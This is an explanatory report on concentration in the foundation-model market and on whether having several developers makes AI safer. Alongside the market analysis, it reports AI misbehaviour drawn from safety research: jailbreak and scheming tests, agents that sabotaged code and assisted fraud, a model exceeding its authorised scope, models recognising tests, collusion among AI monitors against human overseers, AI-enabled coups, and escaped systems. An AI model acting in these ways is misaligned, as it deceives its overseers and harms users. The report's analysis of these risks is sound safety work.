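# Market concentration in foundation models and the safety value of independent providers

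## What is the market for foundation models, and how concentrated is it?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a rash, so a very large number of products are now built on a handful of models.

A model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, the developer's computers process enormous quantities of text, code and images, compare the model's predictions with the real data, and adjust the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The developer pays for training before the first sale and cannot recover the money if the model disappoints. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of what developers charge, puts the cost of training one model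 at between $1 million and $400 million.

Running the finished model, called inference, adds a cost with each request, which uses chip time, memory and electricity. The cost per request falls as the servers get busier. Developers measure this work in tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. They sell it to businesses by the million tokens through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model.

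Whoever holds a model's weights can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and customers only send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify them, and the developer has no practical way to take them back. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

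OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models on the market in December 2026. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) adds Meta, whose closed model Muse Wonder came out in October and was the company's first at that level. Since Meta has released only one such model, it seems safest to count three or four frontier developers, meaning companies whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached so far. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen) follow them, mostly with open-weight models. Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in France, Amazon, Microsoft and several dozen smaller firms also train their own models.

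Some people who work on AI safety want several companies to keep developing foundation models, so that no single failure or decision determines the whole outcome. Others expect more developers to mean a faster and more careless race. The case for pluralism, in which several independent providers supply models of comparable capability, requires four conditions to hold. Enough developers must survive the cost of staying near the frontier. They must be independent, so that each can keep supplying models and make its own safety decisions whatever happens to another, which would not be possible if one supplier could switch them all off. That independence must make AI safer, and the gain in safety must exceed the harm from extra racing, such as developers cutting their testing short to release first.

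Market shares bear mainly on the condition about survival, and they are where most discussions of concentration begin.

### The index and its inputs

Competition authorities summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the market shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. One firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while ten firms with 5% each add a total of 250. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is easier to picture. For example, four firms with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500, and 10,000 divided by 2,500 is four.

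Since December 2023, American authorities have treated a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, which is equivalent to a market of about five and a half equal firms. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of concentration on blockchains, notes that the threshold was 2,500 from 2010 to 2023 and that the current figure restores the one in force from 1982 to 2010. The change matters because some recent work on AI still uses the 2010 threshold.

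Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, to usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than four hundred models through one interface. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider there had 19% of usage, and no other provider reached 16%. The index for about a dozen named providers was 1,149, well below the 1,800 threshold for concentration and equivalent to a market of 8.7 equal-sized firms. The 1,149 is a lower bound because Akimitsu includes small unnamed providers in total usage but does not add their squared shares. On this evidence Akimitsu calls models the least concentrated layer of the AI supply chain, well below the chips and other inputs they depend on.

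The index changes a good deal depending on the data used. Akimitsu also counted frontier models released per developer, using the database of the research organisation Epoch AI, and got an index of about 490 for 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal numbers of releases. It is hard to treat this as a measure of who leads the field, because the sample defines "frontier" loosely enough to include 164 models for that year and counts each model equally, regardless of how many people use it.

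Supply is much more concentrated when the same models are grouped by their developers' country rather than by developer. Akimitsu's index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, the equivalent of 1.8 countries with equal shares. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, released up to July, and could easily change, so 2025, the last full year, is a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone put the index at about 4,000. Two countries therefore dominate the supply of models, even though the index by developer is equivalent to twenty equal firms.

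In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) counted business relationships and found an even more dispersed market. Their software searched more than 13,000 news stories, press releases and company blog posts from November 2022 to October 2026 and extracted every supply deal, investment and partnership it found. By number of relationships, the model layer is as concentrated as a market of 27.6 equal-sized firms. But this count gives a pilot project with a regional bank the same weight as a contract worth billions, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

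The newest spending figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's yearly report on AI in business, published in November. Anthropic received 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) of 4,067, and the remaining 5% of the market could add at most 25 points. That is equivalent to about two and a half equal firms and is more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. A year earlier, the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, for an index of roughly 2,800, so concentration in enterprise API spending rose steeply during 2026.

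Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so its ranking should be treated with some caution. The shares are also estimates. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers for the study between 8 and 26 September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily. Still, a bias towards Anthropic would have to be very large for the true index to be under 1,800.

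Du found the opposite trend over a longer period. The index for the inference market fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within eighteen months. The combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95% to 81%. Du says the market is now "moderately concentrated", but that is true only under the old threshold of 2,500, and 2,086 is still highly concentrated under the current one. Du lists records of prices and models as data sources, but it is unclear where the market shares come from, so the direction of change is probably more reliable than the exact values.

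| What the index counts | Source | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business relationships, November 2022 to October 2026 | Cen and colleagues | about 360 | 27.6 firms |
| Frontier models released per developer, 2025 | Akimitsu | about 490 | 20 firms |
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Akimitsu | 1,149 | 8.7 firms |
| Inference market, early 2026 | Du | 2,086 | 4.8 firms |
| Enterprise API spending, September 2026 | Menlo Ventures | about 4,070 | 2.5 firms |
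| Frontier models by developer's country, January to July 2026 | Akimitsu | about 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

### Why the measures disagree

The figures range from 360 to 5,539 largely because they measure different things, though some of the data are also sloppy. In a November study, *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, the competition lawyer Thomas (2026) considers turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic, and argues that it is difficult to find comparable data that cover the whole market.

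Market shares measured by tokens and by revenue differ because prices vary so much. Among American enterprises, open-weight models accounted for 19% of tokens in September 2026 but only 4% of spending. 岳 gives average prices from the same survey of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens works out to about 4% of spending.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows the same gap between token share and spending share. Vercel hosts web applications and runs a routing service much like OpenRouter. In June 2026, Anthropic received 61% of spending through the service for 32% of the tokens, while open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens for under 4% of spending. Open-weight models had only 11% of Vercel's tokens in April. Vercel later reported that by July they had 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending, and *Open-Weight AI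 Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) cites 56% and 14% for August. Because their token share grew fivefold in four months, current token shares are a weak basis for predicting which providers will still be in business in 2030.

Chinese developers' market share varies the most between measures. They accounted for about 66% of usage on OpenRouter in July, but under 4% of model spending by the American enterprises in the Menlo survey. Chinese models took 89% of those enterprises' spending on open-weight models, but open-weight models took only 4% of their total model spending. Both figures can be right, since one covers usage on a single platform and the other covers spending by American enterprises. The open-weight segment is at least as concentrated as the closed one. Kimi has 61% of open-weight spending, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, GLM with 11%, Meta's Llama with 7% and Qwen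 with 3%, for a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,100.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure. Until recently, nobody outside the companies had good figures. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, explained in August that analysts were relying on card and expense data from the payments company Ramp because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published accounts. Anthropic has since gone public, which should help, but even published revenue can mislead. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that an estimate of $30 billion for Anthropic's annualised revenue in March 2026 was partly the result of gross reporting of resales, which counted money passing through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Customers differ too. Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from enterprises, while OpenAI earned 34% from enterprises and the rest from consumers. A table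 covering only enterprise spending or only consumer subscriptions would therefore leave out most of one company's business.

Even within the enterprise market, the ranking depends on what is measured. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey in which 162 companies named the main platform on which they build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%. Anthropic leads by a wide margin in dollars but is a distant third in this count of customers. This can happen when a few customers are heavy users, or when companies buy a model from one developer and the surrounding software from another.

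Download counts cover only open-weight models, so they exclude the three largest sellers' main products. They also track use only loosely, because one download may serve millions of people or none, and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which traces download shares from June 2020 to September 2025, had to filter out inauthentic activity before comparing developers. Web traffic data counts people who visit a chatbot's site but misses software that calls a model through an API. That omission is becoming more serious, since agents already generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

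OpenRouter's data, the source of the reassuring figure of 1,149, are unusually good in that they record actual paid requests across every major developer. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), which uses data on 380 trillion tokens from the service, estimates that OpenRouter carries only about 2% of global use. In May 2026 it was handling about 100 trillion tokens a month, while Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion. OpenRouter has grown very quickly since then, and so have other channels. Agents alone now use some 131 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter.

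OpenRouter's unrepresentative users are a bigger problem than its size. Borri and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represent sophisticated users and software developers, and 70% of the accounts use at least two providers. A router attracts customers who want to shop around. An office worker with a ChatGPT subscription, a bank with a direct contract with Anthropic and a phone owner whose assistant runs on Gemini all bypass it, and these customers are the least likely to switch. OpenRouter usage therefore probably makes the market look more open than it is.

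Lambert, who maintains a dashboard of open-model adoption statistics, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). One reason is that large cloud companies host many open models for their customers and do not publish usage by type of model. Lambert instead looks at how well a few start-ups that specialise in running open models are doing. Thomas argues that where market shares cannot be measured properly, competition authorities have to stop treating market definition, the measurement of shares and the judgement of market power as separate steps, and look directly at the effects on competition. Thomas also calls for more surveys.

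### A contested lead

Market shares describe a market at only one point in time. Two firms that swap the lead every few months are under more competitive pressure than two that have divided the customers between them, but both pairs can have the same concentration index. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes replacing the single number with a dashboard of separate indices for market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in rank, ease of switching and access to strategic inputs.

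The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, takes a similar approach. Its evidence of changes at the top of the market is the best reason to doubt that the market has settled. The number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period, in every segment of the market.

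The brief measures leadership with what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, a curve made up of the cheapest model that reaches each level of quality. A developer is on the frontier if one of its models lies on the curve. The number of developers on the frontier has grown from two to eight in three years, and now includes large technology companies and specialist newcomers from both the United States and China. None of them has a secure position, since a model typically stays on the curve for only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaces it.

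So leadership has changed hands repeatedly, and customers have benefited. The same brief still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" because of the cost of entry, and expects the risks to competition to grow. The risks it identifies are that a few firms control the chips, data and skilled staff, that early leaders learn from their users and extend their lead, and that companies which own clouds and widely used software can steer customers towards their own models. It also cautions against relying too heavily on the price index. An agent uses far more tokens per task than a chatbot, so a customer's total bill may rise while the price per token falls.

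### Many sellers, few leaders

These findings are consistent because the market for adequate models is different from the market for the most capable ones. Most requests do not need the best model. A company that sorts customer emails or summarises meeting notes wants something good enough at the lowest price, and dozens of models qualify. Such work uses a huge number of tokens, and a usage index counts each one the same as a token used to find a flaw in an operating system.

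Du's data show prices falling steadily for cheaper models but not for flagship models. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for models under $0.50 per million input tokens, and about every 1.6 years for mid-priced models. For flagship models, above $5, Du found no steady decline, and a falling exponential curve explains only 3% of the variation in price. Competition among flagship models comes suddenly. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it charged $0.55, while OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15. Developers of the best models can charge a premium until a competitor matches them, and then they need a better model to keep charging it.

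Not all eight developers on the OECD's frontier make the most capable models, because a developer can also earn a place on that curve by offering a middling model very cheaply. Rankings by capability alone give a shorter list. Mozilla reproduces the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of standard tests, as it stood on 1 September 2026, when the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The two groups were a few points apart on the index, or a few months of progress. That is close enough for most buyers, but the gap matters a great deal for some purposes, and many enterprises appear to think so, judging by their spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together collected 69% of what enterprises spent on deploying AI in 2026, up from 50% a year before, even as open models gained in usage. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures whom 岳 quotes, attributes this to the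 extreme difficulty of building a frontier model, and adds that no company's lead is permanent.

Usage is also a poor measure of the market for the most capable models, because some of them are not on general sale. The OECD notes that Anthropic limited its Mythos models to a select group of companies on cybersecurity grounds, and treats this as a possible source of unfair advantage for those companies. Models that only a few partners can use, or that a developer keeps for its own research, barely register in token counts or API spending, though they may be the ones that matter most for safety.

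The relevant market depends on the harm in question. If the concern is that one model's failure would paralyse thousands of ordinary businesses, the many sellers of adequate models are real alternatives, and Akimitsu's figure of 8.7 equal firms is a reasonable, if optimistic, starting point. If the concern is what the most capable systems can do, or what their owners decide to do with them, there are three or four developers, depending on whether we count Meta, whose first frontier model is two months old. Three equal firms would score 3,333 on the index and four would score 2,500, both above the American threshold.

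## How could having several developers make AI safer?

Whether three or four frontier developers are enough depends on how additional developers are supposed to reduce the danger. Supporters of pluralism cite at least six mechanisms. Some help only if several developers have to fail before anyone is hurt. Others make each developer less likely to fail, which matters most when a single failure can cause harm.

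### One failure or five

Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers each have an independent 5% chance of a serious safety failure. The example shows how much the safety effect of having several developers depends on the kind of risk.

In a weakest-link risk, one developer's failure is enough to cause the harm. The chance that at least one of the five fails is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

In a redundancy risk, the harm occurs only if every developer fails. The chance of that is:

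0.05⁵ = 0.0000003, or about 3 in 10 million

With a single developer, both risks would be 5%. Going from one developer to five makes the weakest-link risk four and a half times larger and the redundancy risk 160,000 times smaller. Most of the practical gain from redundancy comes from adding the second developer, which cuts the redundancy risk from 5% to 0.25% while raising the weakest-link risk to 9.75%.

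The gain from redundancy depends on developers failing independently. Suppose each developer still has a 5% chance of failing, but this includes a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes all five fail together. The chance that all five fail is then about 1%, roughly 32,000 times higher than if their failures were independent. The weakest-link risk, that at least one developer fails, falls only slightly, to about 19%.

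The 5% chance of failure could also change. If five developers each cut their own chance to about 1%, together they would pose no more weakest-link risk than one developer at 5%. Testing by rivals, parallel safety research and pressure from customers could all lower each developer's chance of failure, while racing could raise it.

### Switching away from a faulty model

If a model turns out to be faulty, or its developer withdraws it, users who have an alternative can switch to it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a small number of foundation models support applications across many sectors and countries, which creates "systemic dependencies". The first edition (2025) gave finance and healthcare as examples of sectors where a problem in one model could cause failures everywhere at once. It also found little research on how to predict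 or prevent such failures.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the situation to a country that depends on a single crop, where one blight can cause a famine. Its industry example is Amazon, which required most of its engineers to use its coding agent, Kiro, and also cut a large part of its corporate staff. In March 2026, Amazon's online store failed several times within days. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. The staff cuts make it hard to know how much the agent contributed.

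Switching providers requires a second model that is good enough, software that works with it, and enough chips to serve everyone who switches at once. Chips could be in short supply. Anthropic receives more than half of American enterprises' API spending, so if spending roughly reflects how much work the models do, its competitors might have to more than double their output to replace it.

Individual companies also cannot judge their own backup plans. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British regulators' rules for financial firms, argues that a firm's plan for replacing a supplier must account for what the rest of the sector depends on, which no single firm can fully see. For example, a bank may have a sensible backup that hundreds of other banks are also counting on.

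Switching to another developer's model does not help if that model has the same fault, a danger that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) links partly to the large overlap in developers' training data. It also does not help with harm that nobody notices until it is too late. Switching works best for outages and visible errors, which users can notice in time to act.

### Rivals as testers

A developer may overlook faults in its own model, or prefer not to find them. Its competitors have the expertise and the motive to look for them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their results in August.

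OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. One was whether the models obey a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

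Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 in most respects, but the other three OpenAI models cooperated with harmful requests more readily than comparable Claude models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that they gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

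Anthropic published a comparison in which a competitor's model beat its flagship, which is encouraging. OpenAI also found it useful to see its models in situations that its own tests did not cover, such as whistleblowing. But the comparisons were rough. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that its testers had developed by attacking particular models, mostly its own, so Claude scored well partly because the attacks were developed against other models. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader. All the models were already on sale, so the tests could not affect the decision to release them.

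The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools that same month over an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had used Claude while building new GPT models. AINews reported that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wanted to extend joint testing to more areas and other developers, but eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic as expecting such exercises to be "a small part" of its safety evaluation.

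OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models in 2026. They and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

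Ehsan lists several obstacles to competitors testing each other's models. Testing would show a competitor where a model fails. It would also produce outputs that the competitor could use for distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. And if a developer released a model despite a rival's written warning and someone got hurt, the warning would be damaging evidence in court. Companies can avoid that legal risk by refusing to be tested, so Ehsan doubts that a voluntary scheme can last. The opposite danger is that two leading companies approve each other's models, which would hinder newcomers without improving safety.

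Developers can still test rivals' models without a deal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud when acting as autonomous agents. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic has also released Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source tool for automated auditing, so anyone can run similar checks.

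Competing developers bring practical experience of building advanced models to safety testing, and their models provide results for comparison. A 70% refusal rate, for example, is hard to interpret until another company's model answers the same questions. Rivals may not be needed for the testing itself, since an outside evaluator could test a monopolist's model just as well. OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with such evaluators, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raises doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release.

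### Several safety methods at once

Nobody knows which safety methods will keep working as models improve. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable and that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave. It therefore makes sense to try several approaches at once, and separate companies are more likely to do that than one company with one research director.

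The difference in how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models handled factual questions is a small example. Anthropic's models avoided errors by declining to answer, while OpenAI's were more useful but less accurate. Zaremba suggested that the best policy was somewhere in between, which is easier to see when the two extremes can be compared.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general case for diversity. It proposes using independent "judge" models to assess many different AI models, and a router to send each request to the most suitable one. The argument relies partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 90% of the time, and a majority of five is right 94% of the time. The gain is much smaller if the judges tend to make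 the same mistakes. Several members of the team work for Martian, which builds such routers, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

When one developer discovers a good method, the others still have to adopt it. If three companies each try a different method with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one method works is 66%, but the chance that all three do is only 2.7%. For a weakest-link risk, where every company needs a method that works, almost all the benefit therefore comes from copying. Companies publish some of their safety research, but Bengio and colleagues point out that they keep much of what they know about training data, problems during development and internal test results to themselves. Competition gives them a reason to withhold it. A single company could also pay three teams to try three methods and then use the best one everywhere, although its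 managers could cancel two of the projects to save money.

### Checks on concentrated power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. A coup normally needs human supporters, who can refuse to take part, but AI systems could replace them. The researchers' shorter summary for Forethought, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt one.

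They describe three ways this could happen, and having several developers helps with some more than others. It helps most when a few people have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If a rival has a comparable model, the access is no longer exclusive, and others can use that model to defend themselves.

Having several developers gives some protection against secret loyalties, where a developer builds a system that appears to serve its customer but obeys the developer's leader. A government that buys from several companies would expose only some of its systems to any one of them, and could use one company's model to inspect another's. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers.

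Having several developers helps least when a head of state openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him, because he can give every supplier the same order. Laws and limits on how the government may use AI seem more relevant here than the number of companies it buys from.

With more developers, there are also more leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose that each developer's leader has a 5% chance of making an attempt, and that an attempt always succeeds if there is no rival to stop it. With five developers, the rivals would have to defeat about 80% of attempts to keep the overall risk at 5%, the same as with one developer. Whether they could depends on how close they are in capability. This is hard to judge from outside because, as Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Some people conclude that one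 closely supervised project would be safer than several lightly supervised ones.

### Customers who pay for safety

Companies advertise safety. On its release page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Customers may also have influenced OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met the company's standards for staying within authorised limits and telling users what it had done. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that some investment bank analysts considered the decision commercially shrewd. OpenAI sells to large companies and governments, and a data leak or sabotage could have led to fines, claims for damages and a lasting loss of trust. A monopolist would have less to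 fear from unhappy customers, because they could not switch to a competitor.

But buyers have to be able to tell which product is safer. OpenAI designed the Astra test itself, and customers cannot easily check how the model behaves in millions of other situations. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that test results before release often fail to predict what happens afterwards. Quirke and colleagues write that developers have an incentive to test too little and to under-report what they find. Independent rankings could help. The security company Gray Swan compared how often models cheat at their tasks, and the seven that cheated least were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic, according to 24 ore's *Agjentët e OpenAI dhe Anthropic mashtrojnë shumë më pak se rivalët*.

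Better information would still not make customers care about harm to other people. The victim of a fake intimate image, an example that Bengio and colleagues use, is usually not a customer of the company that made the model and cannot punish it by cancelling a subscription. The harm may not reduce the developer's sales, so the developer may lose no money unless the law makes it pay. Some customers also want a dangerous model. A fraudster will choose the model that refuses least, and having more developers to choose from makes such a model easier to find. Customer pressure should therefore reduce harm to customers themselves, such as AI agents deleting their owners' files, but it is a poor defence against harm to others, such as biological weapons.

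### AI systems that check each other

Eric Drexler's argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is about AI systems rather than the companies that develop them. If people cannot fully trust any one very capable system, they could use several to check each other's work. This would fail if the systems colluded to deceive their users, and many researchers have assumed they would. Drexler argues that people can design arrangements that make collusion very difficult.

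Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and succeed even if some of them refuse to join in. Drexler therefore recommends using many systems with different training and conflicting tasks, limiting their communication, and asking them one-off questions. Some would propose answers and others would look for faults, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. If five independent critics each had a 70% chance of spotting a deceptive answer, all five would miss it 0.24% of the time, but adding critics would not help if they colluded.

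Sceptics reply that very intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if it benefited them all. Two systems with quite different goals might both prefer sharing control to letting humans switch them off, and each might be able to predict the other's choice without exchanging a message. This is a serious problem for a simple arrangement in which two systems debate each other. It is less clearly fatal to a large and carefully designed group, and Drexler needs only some arrangements to work, though neither he nor the sceptics have a proof.

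Separate companies provide only part of what Drexler's design requires. Their models may differ more than those of a single developer, but agents from different companies can also communicate online and deal with each other repeatedly, which makes collusion easier. A single developer could, in principle, build a varied and well-isolated set of critics. The case for pluralism here is that companies with different owners and methods are more likely to produce systems with different faults.

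### Which harms need only one failure?

The six mechanisms fall fairly neatly into two groups. Switching, checks on power and AI systems that check each other work through redundancy, since they need at least one developer or system to remain sound. Testing by rivals, parallel research and customer pressure can also reduce weakest-link risks, but only by making individual developers safer. The table applies this distinction to seizures of power and to the main harms that Bengio and colleagues discuss.

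| Harm | What has to fail | Direct effect of more developers | Mechanisms most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage or visible fault in a widely used model | Every usable alternative | Lower risk | Switching, customer pressure |
| Seizure of power using AI | One leader's restraint, and everyone able to stop the attempt | Unclear | Checks on power |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | One developer's safeguards | Higher risk | Testing by rivals, shared safety methods |
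| Cyberattacks, scams and abusive images | One developer's safeguards | Higher risk, though defenders also gain more tools | Testing by rivals, shared safety methods |
| Loss of control over an AI system | One developer's controls, and perhaps everyone else's ability to contain it | Disputed | Testing by rivals, shared safety methods, systems that check each other |
| Job losses and weaker human skills | No particular developer | Little | None directly |

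The simple calculation probably overstates how much having several developers protects against deliberate misuse. It assumes that safeguards fail by chance, but criminals can try every model and use the one with the weakest safeguards. If one of five developers is careless, the care taken by the other four offers little protection.

It is less clear whether having several developers reduces the risk from loss of control. Each additional developer would be another possible source of disaster if one escaped system could do irreversible damage before anyone responded. But having several would be valuable if other companies' systems could detect and contain the escaped one. Which case applies depends on how quickly the damage would spread and whether defenders had comparable models ready to use.

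## What keeps new developers out?

A developer can check, replace or restrain its rivals only if it can afford to develop a new model every few months to keep up with them.

### The barriers one by one

Training is the most visible cost. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that the computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing 3.09-fold a year. At that rate, a comparable model in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion, almost ten times the highest training cost in Du's study. The true cost may well lie between these two figures, because no industry can triple its spending every year for long.

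These estimates cover only the final training run and leave out the many trial models a developer first trains to find a design that works. The dispute over the cost of DeepSeek's V3 model is largely about this omission. In late 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model of 2023. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as evidence that entry is becoming cheap. The research firm SemiAnalysis objected that the $5 million excludes the research needed to make such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat V3 for about $5 million. That is fair, but repeating V3 only gives a company a 2024 model. To reach the frontier, a company has to pay for experiments whose results nobody has published.

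Large developers also benefit from economies of scope, which means one company can serve many uses more cheaply than separate companies could. Adapting a model to a new use costs far less than training it. A newcomer that sells only to lawyers has to recover all its costs from them.

Data is a barrier in two ways. First, Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while newcomers can get less and less for free. Korinek and Vipra report that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers by 2024. Second, a better model attracts more users, whose conversations provide training data that improves the model further.

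Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, turn this feedback into a mathematical model. Each developer's stock of useful data changes as follows:

change in data = η × usage − μ × existing data

Here η is the rate at which the developer turns usage into good training material, and μ is the rate at which old data lose their value. With four firms and the sensitivity that Zhang and Zhang assume, a 1% increase in a model's capability raises its developer's market share by about 1.9%. If η is small enough relative to μ, early leads fade and several firms coexist. If η is above a certain threshold relative to μ, even a tiny lead grows until one firm has the whole market.

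Zhang and Zhang believe that newer training methods are pushing the industry over this threshold. Their simulation cannot establish whether they are right, because they assumed or calibrated its parameters rather than measuring the feedback directly. Goldstein and Salib expect the opposite. Developers now improve models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that succeeded. This requires engineers who can design good problems, but hardly any user data. Too much training on users' approval can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

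The market's history also suggests that user data are a weak barrier. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. Despite that head start, Anthropic later overtook OpenAI among enterprises. User data could become more important for work that is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands.

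Experienced researchers are hard to replace because learning to build a frontier model takes years. Those who can do it prefer employers with plenty of computing power and strong colleagues, so a newcomer must pay them extra to move. The shortage of such researchers is much milder for less advanced models, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), the first version of the 2024 study.

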